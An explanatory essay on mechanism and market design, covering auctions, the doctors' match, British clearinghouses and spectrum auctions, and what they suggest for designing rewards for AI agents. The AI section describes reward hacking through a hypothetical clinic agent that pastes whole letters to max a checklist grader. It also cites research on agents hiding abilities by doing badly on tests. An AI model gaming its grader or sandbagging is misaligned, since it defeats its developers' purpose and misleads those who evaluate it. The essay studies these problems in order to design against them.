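# What market designers learned about incentives, and which lessons apply to rewards for AI agents

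## Mechanisms and rewards: the theory that came before the practice

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. A mechanism designer starts from the outcome she wants and looks for rules that will produce it, whereas an economist analysing an ordinary market takes the rules as given and works out what will happen. Most of the theory dates from the 1960s to the 1980s. Since the 1990s economists have used it to build working institutions, including clearinghouses that place young doctors in hospitals, auctions of radio spectrum and school admission systems. This practical branch is called market design.

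AI developers now face a similar task. They train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, to score as high as possible under a rule the developers write. Agents often find ways to score well that the developers did not intend, much as bidders and applicants found ways to profit from the rules of markets. Whether the market designers' experience helps AI developers depends on how closely the two tasks resemble each other, and judging that takes some theory.

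### Mechanisms, types and honest play

In 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined the field's basic object, the mechanism, as a system in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. More broadly, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. A participant's type is what she privately knows, such as the most she would pay for a painting or the hospital she would most like to work in. The designer wants the outcome to depend on types but sees only messages, so a participant may gain by misreporting her preferences, information or ability.

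In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible when honest play is each participant's best choice, given what she expects the others to do. Designers often also impose a participation constraint, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) defines as the requirement that taking part make nobody worse off.

Roger Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example of a fair-looking rule that fails Hurwicz's test. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each trader knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, and sets the price halfway between the two.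 Suppose the seller's true value is $0 and he expects the buyer to be honest. If he reports $0, he sells for $10 half the time and $50 the other half, for an expected profit of $30. If he reports $80, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but at a price of $90, so his expected profit is 0.5 × $90 = $45. The rule is not incentive-compatible because the seller expects to earn more by lying.

Myerson repairs it by making the lie less profitable. When only one side is eager to trade (a $0 seller or a $100 buyer), the mediator now recommends a trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a profit of $20. An honest $0 seller then expects to make 0.5 × 5/6 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = $33.33. If he claims $80, he expects 0.5 × 5/6 × 80, which is also $33.33, so he no longer gains by lying. The participation constraint limits the eager side's profit to $20, since a buyer who values the object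 at $20 will not pay more. But in one case out of twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides now does not happen.

The repaired rule also depends on what the seller knows when he reports. If he already knew that the buyer had reported $100, claiming $80 would bring him 5/6 × 80 = $66.67, against $50 for honesty. A strategy-proof mechanism avoids this weakness because honest reporting is best whatever the others do. In *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977) called a scheme strategy-proof if it rules out "anyone's advantageously misrepresenting his preferences".

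Strategy-proofness is hard to achieve. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that every nontrivial voting system in which chance plays no role gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to misrepresent her preferences. He derived this from a more general theorem that, if players may have any preferences, only a trivial game can guarantee every player a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A designer who knows something about the preferences in advance can avoid this problem. If participants care about both the outcome and money, and their wealth does not change how much they want the outcome, payments can make honesty their best strategy. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves built such mechanisms in the early 1970s for decisions like whether a town should build a bridge, though the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the payments typically do not add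 up to the cost of the bridge.

### The second-price auction

The simplest mechanism of this family is older. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) considers the sale of a single item by sealed bids. Under the usual rule, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder who offers her full value gains nothing by winning, so she bids less, and how much less she should bid depends on her rivals. Vickrey worked out a simple case in which each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range starting from zero. With N bidders, each should bid (N − 1)/N of her value. A bidder who values the item at $40 should bid $20 against one rival and $32 against four. In less simple cases, the calculation soon becomes very hard.

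Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay the second-highest bid. Shengwu Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) illustrates the effect with a bidder who values the item at $40 and wonders whether to bid $50 instead. The table gives her profit from three bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | She bids $30 | She bids $40 (her true value) | She bids $50 |
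|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $35 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $55 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No other bid beats $40 in any row. In general, if her value is *v*, her bid is *b* and the highest rival bid is *m*, she earns *v* − *m* when she wins and nothing when she loses. She therefore wants to win exactly when *m* is below *v*, and bidding *v* achieves that. Any other bid changes the result only when *m* lies between *b* and *v*. She then wins at a loss if she bid above *v*, or misses a profit if she bid below it. This holds whatever the rivals believe and however they choose their bids, so the auction is strategy-proof and not merely incentive-compatible.

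This works because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Vickrey showed that charging the third-highest bid instead would give bidders a reason to bid above their value. In his simple case, the seller receives the same price on average from a second-price auction as from one in which the winner pays her own bid, because bidders offer less when they expect to pay what they bid.

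Vickrey himself stated the conditions that the proof relies on. Bidders must not collude, and the winner must trust that the second-highest bid is real, since a seller could add a fake one just below the highest. Vickrey suggested that bidders send their bids to a trustworthy third party, who would pass them all to the seller at once.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle narrows a designer's search for the best possible mechanism, which would otherwise have to cover rules of every form. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism with the same outcome in which participants only report their types. An equilibrium is a state of play in which nobody gains by changing only her own behaviour. Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists extended it independently over the following years.

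The ordinary sealed-bid auction shows why the revelation principle holds. Suppose two bidders each bid half their value, as Vickrey's formula prescribes. Now let a mediator ask both for their values, halve the answers and enter the results as bids. A bidder who reports her true value of $40 gets a bid of $20, the same bid she would have chosen herself. If she reports $30, she gets a bid of $15, which she could have made in the original auction and had no reason to prefer. The same argument applies when halving is replaced by whatever the participants were doing before. The mediator carries out each person's strategy for her, including any lies it involves, so she gains nothing by lying to the mediator.

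A theorist can therefore consider only mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. If none of these produces a given outcome, no other mechanism has an equilibrium that does. Myerson uses this to draw a general conclusion about bargaining from his example of the seller and the buyer. Under any procedure that treats the two sides alike, an eager trader and a reluctant one reach a deal at most five times in six. Myerson also extended the principle to cases in which people take hidden actions as well as hold private information. In these cases the mediator recommends actions, and the plan must give people an incentive to follow the recommendations as well as to report honestly.

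The principle does not cover some matters of practical importance. A mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and participants might settle into one of those. Most importantly, the principle assumes that people find an equilibrium.

### From metaphor to rules

That assumption did little harm for early theorists, because they did not expect anyone to use their mechanisms. Li describes these mechanisms as metaphors. In 1973, Hurwicz asked his readers to imagine each person in front of "a console with one or more dials to set", with all the settings together determining who trades what with whom. The dials stood for purchases, bids and haggling, which people already knew how to do, and it did not matter whether a shopper would have recognised the abstract mechanism as incentive-compatible.

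In the 1990s economists began to write rules for real participants, and it began to matter how people understood them. Participants now faced the mechanism itself, as a bidding form or a ranking of hospitals, and its good properties depended on their understanding of it. Li gives several reasons to worry about this. New rules may be unfamiliar, or may look familiar and lead people to rely on habits that no longer suit. Many people apply to a school or a hospital only once, so they cannot learn from experience. A participant may also not believe a designer who assures her that honesty is safe. Even in the second-price auction, where it takes only a few lines to prove that no bid does better than one's true value, laboratory subjects often bid something else.

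In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth, who had led the redesign of the American doctors' clearinghouse, compared moving from economic theory to market design with moving from physics to bridge building. A simple model of a suspension bridge has gravity and perfectly rigid beams, but the engineer also has to deal with soil, metal, wind and water, often using physical or computational models because the equations have no neat solution. Roth argued that market designers likewise have "a responsibility for detail" and need experiments and computer simulations as well as theorems.

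### Rewards for AI agents

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to high scores and less likely when they lead to low ones. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score, and the grader is the program, model or person that computes it for an agent's work. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the manual for a service the company is winding down, describes a training loop that repeats over many prompts. The system draws several responses to each prompt, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use graders to test agents, and one task may have several graders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a grader for that purpose as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance.

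A developer's true objective is usually too expensive or too vague to score, so training uses a proxy reward, a measurable score that takes its place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three common sources of proxy rewards: a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, another AI model acting as a judge, and a program such as a set of software tests. Each source leaves out part of what the developer cares about, and problems arise when the proxy ranks two pieces of work differently from the true objective.

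Suppose a clinic trains an agent to summarise long letters from specialists so that a doctor can take in each one at a glance. The clinic has a checklist of ten facts for each letter, and the grader awards a tenth of a point for each fact in the summary. A good sixty-word summary includes the seven facts that matter and scores 0.7. Early in training the score tracks quality, because the agent is learning to include important facts it had left out. But occasionally an attempt copies out a long passage and scores higher because it covers more of the checklist. Training makes such attempts more common, until the agent returns the entire letter, which scores 1.0 and saves the doctor no time.

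This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The agent in the example need not understand the grader or intend to deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues use a formal definition from earlier work, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the expected value of the true objective, as it does here once copying takes over. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. OpenAI's *Graders* offers a practical test, since a model that has hacked its grader will get high scores from the grader but low ones from human experts judging the same work.

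The clinic's rules rewarded something other than the behaviour it wanted, a mistake a mechanism designer would recognise. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Eduardo Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches terms from game theory with their counterparts in reinforcement learning. The table adapts some of these pairs and adds examples from the bargaining problem and the clinic.

| Mechanism design | AI reward design | Examples |
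|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward function plus the rules of the environment | The mediator's pricing rule; the checklist grader and the freedom to write at any length |
| Honest play | Intended behaviour | The seller reports $0; the agent writes a short summary |
| Profitable misreport | Reward hack | The seller claims $80; the agent copies the letter |
| Incentive-compatible mechanism | Reward function under which hacking does not pay | The rule with a 5/6 chance of trade; a grader that also penalises length, if no other shortcut remains |

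An AI agent's type has to include what the agent can do and find out, as well as its preferences. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) defines type this way and builds its theory on the premise that an agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but cannot fake an ability it lacks. With this broader definition, the paper proves a revelation principle for AI agents, in which the designer looks for rules that make it best for an agent both to report its type honestly and to act as instructed. The paper allows "preferences" to mean either something the AI system really is optimising, which its developers cannot see, or shorthand for choices coherent enough to look like optimisation.

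The correspondence in the table is a hypothesis, since a score that changes an agent's weights may not influence it the way money influences a bidder. Testing it means taking lessons that market designers learned in practice, finding the conditions each one relied on, and checking whether those conditions hold when the participant is a program in training. Three lessons matter most: testing and revision, because participants find weaknesses that designers miss; robustness to misreporting, so that no participant can gain by being dishonest, whatever others do; and simplicity, so that participants can see that honesty is their best strategy.

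## The doctors' match, 1945 to 1998: from a theorem to a tested clearinghouse

American hospitals began to offer internships, now called residencies, around 1900. At first, medical students looked for them around graduation. A hospital could get ahead of its rivals by making offers a little sooner, so offers came earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, hospitals were hiring students two years before graduation. At that point hospitals knew little about how a student would perform, and students had seen too little clinical medicine to know what they wanted to do.

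Economists call this process unravelling. Both sides must be willing to take part, since an early offer achieves nothing if students turn it down. Niederle, Roth and Ünver (2010), in *Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply*, model a market in which workers' quality becomes known only late. In their model's equilibrium, inefficiently early hiring happens only when demand and supply are roughly in balance.

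In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and reference letters until a set date. This stopped the unravelling, but now a student with an offer from one hospital and a place on the waiting list of a better one wanted to delay answering for as long as possible. Waiting lists hardly moved until the deadline, when people made hasty decisions that they often regretted and sometimes went back on. After several years of adjusting the deadlines, the profession set up a national clearinghouse modelled on regional ones in Philadelphia and Boston. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, but then each submitted a ranked list, and an algorithm turned the lists into assignments. The organisers soon dropped their first algorithm because it gave participants bad incentives. They introduced the second in 1951, and into the 1970s hospitals filled more than 95% of positions through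 the match.

Nobody had to accept the results. A student and a hospital that preferred each other to their assignments could have made their own arrangement. The clearinghouse lasted because its algorithm left almost no such pairs.

### Stable matching and deferred acceptance

A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs, meaning two parties who would both rather have each other than what they were given. Such parties can find each other easily even in a large market. Roth points out that a student who received her third choice needs only two phone calls, to her first and second choices, to learn whether she is part of a blocking pair.

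In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists in a simple market of this kind. They proved it by giving a procedure, called deferred acceptance, that finds one. Suppose three students apply to three hospitals with one post each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lakeside | Mercy |
| Ben | City | Mercy | Lakeside |
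| Chloe | Mercy | Lakeside | City |
| City | Chloe | Ana | Ben |
| Mercy | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Lakeside | Ana | Chloe | Ben |

1. Each student applies to her or his first choice. City receives Ana and Ben, holds Ana's application and rejects Ben. Mercy holds Chloe's.
2. Ben applies to Mercy, his second choice. Mercy prefers him to Chloe, so it holds his application and rejects hers.
3. Chloe applies to Lakeside, which has no other applicant. Nobody has a new application to make, so the held applications become final. Ana goes to City, Ben to Mercy and Chloe to Lakeside.

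The hospitals defer acceptance by committing to nobody until the end, which makes the result stable. If a student prefers another hospital to her own, she has already applied there, and it turned her away for someone it liked better.

The procedure also works with the hospitals making offers and the students holding or rejecting them. City then makes an offer to Chloe, Mercy to Ben and Lakeside to Ana. Each student has one offer, so the process stops after the first round. This matching is also stable, but Ana and Chloe do worse than before, while City and Lakeside do better. Roth showed in 1984 that the 1951 algorithm was equivalent to this hospital-proposing version. The match's organisers had arrived at it eleven years before Gale and Shapley published their procedure.

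In general, as in the example, each student gets the best post she could have in any stable matching when students propose, and the worst when hospitals propose. The same number of people find work either way, because every stable matching fills the same posts and employs the same applicants.

The student-proposing version is also strategy-proof for students, but not for hospitals. The example above proves that no stable mechanism can make honesty best for everyone. With honest lists, it has only two stable matchings, so a stable mechanism must choose one of them. If the mechanism chooses the one the students prefer, City can gain by listing only Chloe, because the only stable matching for the new lists sends her to City. If it chooses the one the hospitals prefer, Chloe gets her last choice, City. She can then gain by leaving City off her list, because the only stable matching for those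 lists gives her Lakeside.

### The British clearinghouses

The American clearinghouse might have succeeded for reasons other than stability. Better evidence comes from Britain, where by the late 1960s hospitals were hiring students a year and a half before graduation. A Royal Commission recommended clearinghouses on the American model. Nobody yet knew that the choice of algorithm mattered, so different regions invented different algorithms. The table shows how these had fared by 2002, according to Roth.

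| Clearinghouse | Type of rule | Stable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, from 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | In use |
| Cardiff | Deferred acceptance | Yes | In use |
| Edinburgh, from 1967 | Priority | No | Abandoned |
| Birmingham | Priority | No | Abandoned |
| Newcastle | Priority | No | Abandoned |
| Sheffield | Priority | No | Abandoned |
| Cambridge | Linear programming | No | In use |
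| London Hospital | Linear programming | No | In use |

Newcastle's priority rule multiplied the rank a student gave a hospital by the rank the hospital gave the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. It broke ties in the student's favour. With the lists above, it first matches Ana with City and Chloe with Mercy, since each pairing combines a student's first choice with a hospital's second. Ben is left with Lakeside, although he prefers Mercy and Mercy prefers him to Chloe. He and Mercy could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, because pairs with a product of one are matched before all others.

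Many people in Newcastle made this kind of agreement. Kagel and Roth (2000), in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, report that by 1981, when the region gave up its scheme, 80% of the lists from students and hospitals contained a single name, which was a mutual first choice. Participation was compulsory, but people arranged their matches in advance and then submitted lists as a formality.

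Cambridge and the London Hospital are exceptions, because their rules were unstable but survived. The London rule gave 36 points for a first choice, 28 for a second, 21 for a third and so on, and then looked for the assignment with the highest total. Even a student and a hospital that ranked each other first might not be matched under this rule. In the simulated markets in Ünver's *On the Survival of Some Unstable Two-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, such pairs were matched only 73% of the time. Roth suspected that the Cambridge and London rules survived because each served the graduates of a single medical school, in a community small enough for social pressure to discourage side deals.

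There are also exceptions among stable clearinghouses. Law firms in Vancouver left one in 1995, and the dental specialty of periodontics left another in 1997. The British regions also differed in size and local custom, so comparing them cannot prove that the algorithms caused the different outcomes.

### The same algorithms in a laboratory

Kagel and Roth therefore compared the Newcastle and Edinburgh algorithms in a laboratory, where they could keep everything else the same. Each market had 12 subjects, six as firms and six as workers, and half of each group were "high productivity". A match with a high-productivity partner paid about $15, and one with a low-productivity partner paid about $5. Each market had three periods, and a firm could make one offer in each. Matching in the first period cost each partner $2, matching in the second cost $1, and matching in the third was free. But waiting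 was risky because several firms might make their last offer to the same worker, and anyone left unmatched earned nothing.

The subjects first played ten markets without a clearinghouse. Their hiring unravelled, and the total they paid for early matches rose from an average of $5.46 per market in the first five to $7.74 in the next five. They then played 15 more markets in which one of the two algorithms replaced the last period. Both groups received the same instructions. At first the cost of early matching fell slightly under both algorithms, but in the last five markets it averaged $6.14 under the Newcastle algorithm and $1.74 under deferred acceptance. Each average comes from only three sessions, but the difference was statistically significant and in the direction that the British history suggested.

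The experiment also showed how the change came about, which field records could not. Roth had expected people to try a new clearinghouse and judge it by the results. Instead, the subjects kept seeking early matches, and some entered the clearinghouse only because they failed to get one. Under the Newcastle algorithm, 14% of the high-productivity subjects got a low-productivity partner, compared with 3.3% under deferred acceptance. Subjects who had bad experiences tried harder to match early next time, while those who had good ones learned to wait. Workers learned to refuse early offers before firms learned to stop making them.

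People abandon an unstable rule only if they lose enough by staying with it. In other sessions, Kagel and Roth cut the value of a match between two high-productivity subjects by $5 and left the cost of matching early unchanged. The algorithms then produced much the same behaviour.

Ünver used a similar design to test the matching rules that had survived in Cambridge and London. With human subjects, the London rule prevented early matching no better than the Newcastle rule, and both did worse than deferred acceptance. The London rule also paired far more people with partners of the other productivity level, about 30% of those matched, compared with 10% under the Newcastle rule. Low-productivity subjects contributed to this by shortening their lists, since the London rule favors outcomes that leave few people unmatched.

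Ünver then replaced the people with genetic algorithms, programs that keep a population of strategies, copy the ones that earn more and vary them at random. Over the same 25 markets, deferred acceptance again did best. But when the programs played 40 markets without a clearinghouse and 120 with one, the London rule eventually prevented early matching as well as deferred acceptance did, while the Newcastle rule still did worse. Ünver's *Backward Unraveling over Time*, an earlier simulation study, had found the same long-run success for the London rule. The programs had learned to manipulate their lists until the London rule produced nearly stable matchings, which removed the reason to match early.

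Roth concluded that some kinds of strategic behaviour come more naturally to people than others, and that programs with many strategies to choose from might learn to manipulate unstable rules more thoroughly than human subjects do. The extra manipulation happened to help in London's case, but in general, how a rule works with people over 15 rounds may not predict well how it works with a program that keeps searching.

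### Couples

By the 1970s the American clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), had a problem that the simple theory does not cover. More medical students were married to each other and wanted two jobs in the same city. Until 1983 the rules made each couple name a "leading member", whom the algorithm placed first before looking for a nearby post for the other partner. A couple might receive one excellent job and one poor one in Boston when two hospitals in New York would have taken them both. Many couples avoided the match and approached hospitals directly. A new rule that let couples rank pairs of jobs brought them back but undermined the theory.

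Suppose Dev and Ella will accept only one pair of posts, City for him and Mercy for her. Finn is single and prefers City to Mercy. City prefers Dev to Finn, but Mercy prefers Finn to Ella. The couple applies, and both hospitals hold their applications. Finn applies to City, which rejects him because it has Dev. He then applies to Mercy, which takes him and rejects Ella. Dev withdraws from City because the couple will not split up, and City would now take Finn. But if Finn moves to City, Mercy has an empty post, so the couple can apply again and displace him. The same steps then repeat, because this market has no stable matching.

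Deferred acceptance works in a simple market because hospitals never regret a rejection, but they sometimes do when couples take part. In the mid-1990s, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year belonged to couples. Some applicants also needed a first-year post to go with a second-year one, and some hospital programmes passed their unfilled posts to other programmes. Roth found that under these conditions all the reassuring theorems could fail, including the one that a stable matching exists. The theorem that no stable mechanism makes honesty best for everyone still held.

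### Building an algorithm without a theorem

In the mid-1990s students began to lose confidence in the match. Student organisations and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen asked whether it favoured hospitals, and students discussed how to game it. In 1995 the NRMP's board asked Roth to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one. He worked with Elliott Peranson, whose company ran matches for several professions.

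*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes an algorithm in which applicants propose to hospitals and instabilities are repaired as they arise. It starts with every post empty and brings in one applicant or couple at a time. Each newcomer applies down their preference list until a hospital accepts, and anyone displaced does the same. When one member of a couple loses a post and the other has to withdraw from theirs, the algorithm adds the hospital with the withdrawn post to a list for checking. It later looks for applicants who would form a blocking pair with that hospital and lets them apply again from the top of their lists. Once no blocking pairs remain, it brings in the next applicant or couple.

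No theorem guaranteed that this process would end, and nobody knew whether the order of applicants would affect who got which job. Roth and Peranson tested both questions on the lists that real applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995. The algorithm found a stable matching every time. The order made no difference to the result in most runs, and in most of the others it changed the posts of only two applicants. But it affected how often the algorithm ran into loops. With the 1994 lists, one version that brought in couples first had 59 loops, while the versions that left couples until last had none. The designers therefore put single applicants first.

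The same method could settle the dispute over whether the match favoured hospitals. The old algorithm was mostly hospital-proposing, so Roth and Peranson ran it and an applicant-proposing algorithm on five years of preference lists and counted the applicants whose result changed. They also estimated how many applicants could have got a better post by misreporting their preferences.

| Year | Applicants | Got a different post under the new algorithm | Could gain by misreporting, old algorithm (at most) | Could gain by misreporting, new algorithm (at most) |
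|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 11 | 9 |

The choice of algorithm affected only about one applicant in a thousand. Some of the departures from simple theory occurred, but they were very small. Of more than 100,000 applicants over the five years, two had a job under one algorithm but not under the other.

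Roth and Peranson could not test every possible false list, so they used a shortcut to estimate how many applicants could gain from one. In a simple market, an applicant who can gain from any false list can gain as much by cutting the end off her true one, as Chloe did when she dropped City. Roth and Peranson first checked that this was close enough to true in the real market. They then cut every matched applicant's list just above the post he or she had received, ran the algorithm, restored the lists of those who had done no better, and repeated these steps. For the old algorithm in 1995, they began with 18,170 shortened lists and were left with 16 after 14 runs. Even 16 may be too high, because some of those applicants may have gained only from other people's cuts.

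Hospitals had slightly more room to gain under the new algorithm than under the old, as the theory of simple markets predicts. A refined estimate for 1995 put the maximum number of programmes that could gain at 22 of about 3,700 under the new algorithm, compared with 12 under the old.

### Whether the lists were honest

These calculations treat the submitted lists as true preferences. If applicants had already learned to game the old algorithm, the lists would hide the problem the designers were looking for. Chloe's market, for example, has two stable matchings when the lists are honest, but only one once she leaves City off hers. Someone who saw only the submitted lists would conclude that it did not matter which side proposed and that no applicant could gain by misreporting. The NRMP's data might have looked reassuring for the same reason.

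More data from the match could not settle this, because nobody knew the applicants' true preferences. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets with random preferences, which they knew. In a market with 1,000 applicants and 1,000 posts, where every applicant ranked every hospital, more than 90% of applicants would get different posts depending on which side proposed. Real applicants, however, rank only hospitals that have interviewed them, and most list fewer than 15. In simulated markets with lists of 15 and more than 10,000 applicants, the share fell below 0.1%. This was about the same as in the real match, although the simulated lists contained no misreporting. The test was also demanding because it used random preferences, and the share is smaller when applicants agree about which hospitals are best.

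The large market and short lists were thus enough to explain the reassuring figures. The NRMP could advise applicants to rank hospitals honestly because very few could gain by misreporting, those few could not tell who they were, and everyone else could only lose by trying. Surveys find that some applicants still do not rank honestly. This protection depends on interviews taking enough time and money to keep the lists short. Roth warned that the result might change if electronic communication let applicants approach many more hospitals.

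### Roth's case for engineering

The NRMP's board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997, and the match first used it in March 1998. Many people had expected a bitter fight, since a gain for applicants seemed to mean a loss for hospitals. Student groups had argued that a change of city could matter a great deal to the few applicants affected, whereas a hospital would barely notice the difference between its seventh choice and its seventeenth. Roth had posted interim reports on a web page and discussed his findings with both sides, and the dispute faded once they saw how few positions were at stake.

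The engineering approach that Roth recommends combines theory, computation, history and laboratory experiments, and each contributed something different to the redesign. Theory identified stability as the property to look for, suggested how to build the algorithm and showed what might go wrong. Its theorems established what always happens in simple markets and its counterexamples what can happen in complicated ones, but computation was needed to provide what Roth calls "a sense of magnitudes". The history of earlier clearinghouses persuaded the doctors' organisations to consider only stable algorithms, and laboratory experiments made it seem less likely that this history was a coincidence.

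Roth also credits "unanticipated good luck". The complications that kept the theorems from applying could have made stable matchings rare or misreporting profitable, and the theory of the time did not explain why this didn't happen.

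## Spectrum auctions from 1990: rules written, exploited and rewritten

Around 1990, governments that had long given radio spectrum licences away began to sell them, and bidders found weaknesses in one set of rules after another. These companies were better placed to profit from the rules than the young doctors in the match, who had little chance of doing so. There were few bidders, a single licence could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and several companies hired game theorists to study the rules.

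### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's government held its first spectrum auctions in 1990 and, on a consulting firm's advice, used Vickrey's second-price auction. It set no minimum price, and some licences attracted hardly any competition. The economist John McMillan reported in 1994 that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid of NZ$6, and that another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Consultants had forecast NZ$250 million, but according to Milgrom's *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2004), the sales raised NZ$36 million.

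The winners had done nothing improper, but the government was embarrassed because everyone could see their profits. It switched to first-price auctions, which hid the profits without guaranteeing higher prices. A minimum price would have dealt with the problem more directly. The extreme cases may also make the auctions look worse than they were. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that the country's cellular licences sold for about as much as comparable American ones, after adjusting for demographics.

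Milgrom considers it a more serious fault that the government sold seven nearly identical television licences in separate, simultaneous auctions. Vickrey's proof that bidding honestly is best covers only a single item, and a firm that wanted one of the seven licences had to guess which auction would have the least competition. One bidder offered NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. Another bid for only one and paid NZ$200,000. Sky Network TV won four and paid NZ$401,000 for each. Switching to first-price auctions did not remove this guesswork.

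Australia sold two satellite-television licences by first-price sealed bids. A winner could withdraw without penalty, and the licence then went to the next-highest bid. When the government opened the bids, it found that a newcomer to the industry had made the highest bid, the next highest and the one after that. The newcomer withdrew them in turn until it held both licences at much lower prices. According to McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World*, one price fell from A$212 million to A$117 million and the other from A$177 million to A$77 million. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, says that two bidders used this tactic. A sealed bid normally commits a bidder before it knows its rivals' offers, but by making many bids the newcomer could choose its price after seeing them.

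### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to award licences after hearings in which lawyers argued for rival applicants. In the early 1980s it switched to lotteries, which many speculators entered. In 1993 Congress told the FCC to start auctioning licences by July 1994. The FCC based its auction design largely on two proposals, one by Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who were advising Pacific Bell, and one by Preston McAfee, who was advising Airtouch.

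The designers rejected sealed bids because nobody knew what the new licences were worth. When bidders estimate the same uncertain value, the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated it most, a danger economists call the winner's curse. Bidders who see one another's bids can correct their estimates and bid less cautiously. The FCC therefore held the auction in rounds. After each round it published the bids, and the highest bid on each licence stood until someone beat it by a minimum percentage. Winners paid what they had bid. Roth notes that New Zealand's experience had made a second-price rule look politically unwise.

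Bidding on every licence stayed open until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. Suppose two equivalent licences cover San Francisco, and bidding on one closes at $50 million while the price of the other is still rising. A firm that loses the second at $70 million would have paid $60 million for the first, but can no longer bid on it. If both stay open, the firm can switch to whichever is cheaper, which brings the prices together. Milgrom reports that close substitutes sold for similar prices in these auctions, which often didn't happen under older designs.

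Keeping every licence open for bidding let a bidder wait, learn from others' bids and reveal its own interest only at the end. If everyone did this, the early rounds would reveal nothing and the auction might last for months. Milgrom and Wilson proposed an activity rule to prevent this. A bidder's activity in a round is the number of licences on which it already has the high bid or makes a new bid. Its eligibility is the maximum activity it is allowed in a round. The bidder's deposit sets its eligibility for the first round. In a simple version of the rule, its eligibility in each later round equals its activity in the round before.

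Suppose two bidders each pay a deposit that makes them eligible for ten licences. The first bids on all ten. In round two it has the high bid on four and makes new bids on three more, so it is active on seven and can never be active on more than that in later rounds. It can still move its bids from expensive licences to cheaper ones. The second bidder bids on one licence in round one and watches the rest, so it can now win at most one, however much it learns. The FCC's version counted the population each licence covered instead of the number of licences, but worked the same way.

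*Discovering Auctions* (Teytelboym 2021) points out that the design closely resembles a process economists had long imagined to explain market prices, in which each price adjusts until supply equals demand. The classical versions of this process did not account for traders' incentives. The activity rule helped make such a process usable with bidders who had reasons to hide their demand.

The FCC drew on the Australian case when it required deposits and set a penalty for withdrawals. A bidder who withdrew a winning bid owed the difference if the licence then sold for less. Under this rule, the Australian newcomer would have owed A$95 million for replacing its bid of A$212 million with one of A$117 million, so withdrawing the higher bid would have saved it nothing.

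The first auction, in July 1994, offered ten nationwide licences and raised $617 million, according to CEPA (2023), a consulting firm. Governments in many other countries adopted the format.

### Signals in the last three digits

Bidders soon found they could send messages through their bids. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, with 153 bidders and 1,479 licences. Each licence belonged to a numbered market, and bidders could choose their bids to the dollar. USWest and McLeod both wanted a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod also held the high bids in two Iowa markets, Waterloo ($287,000) and Marshalltown ($56,000).

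| Round | Rochester (market 378) | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod bids $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest bids $875,000 | USWest bids $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod bids $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod bids $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest bids $1,059,000 | | USWest bids $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod bids $69,000 |

USWest used the last three digits of its Iowa bids to signal that it was punishing McLeod for bidding in Rochester. McLeod had to pay more to become the high bidder in Iowa again, and it stopped bidding in Rochester. The punishment cost USWest nothing, because McLeod outbid it both times.

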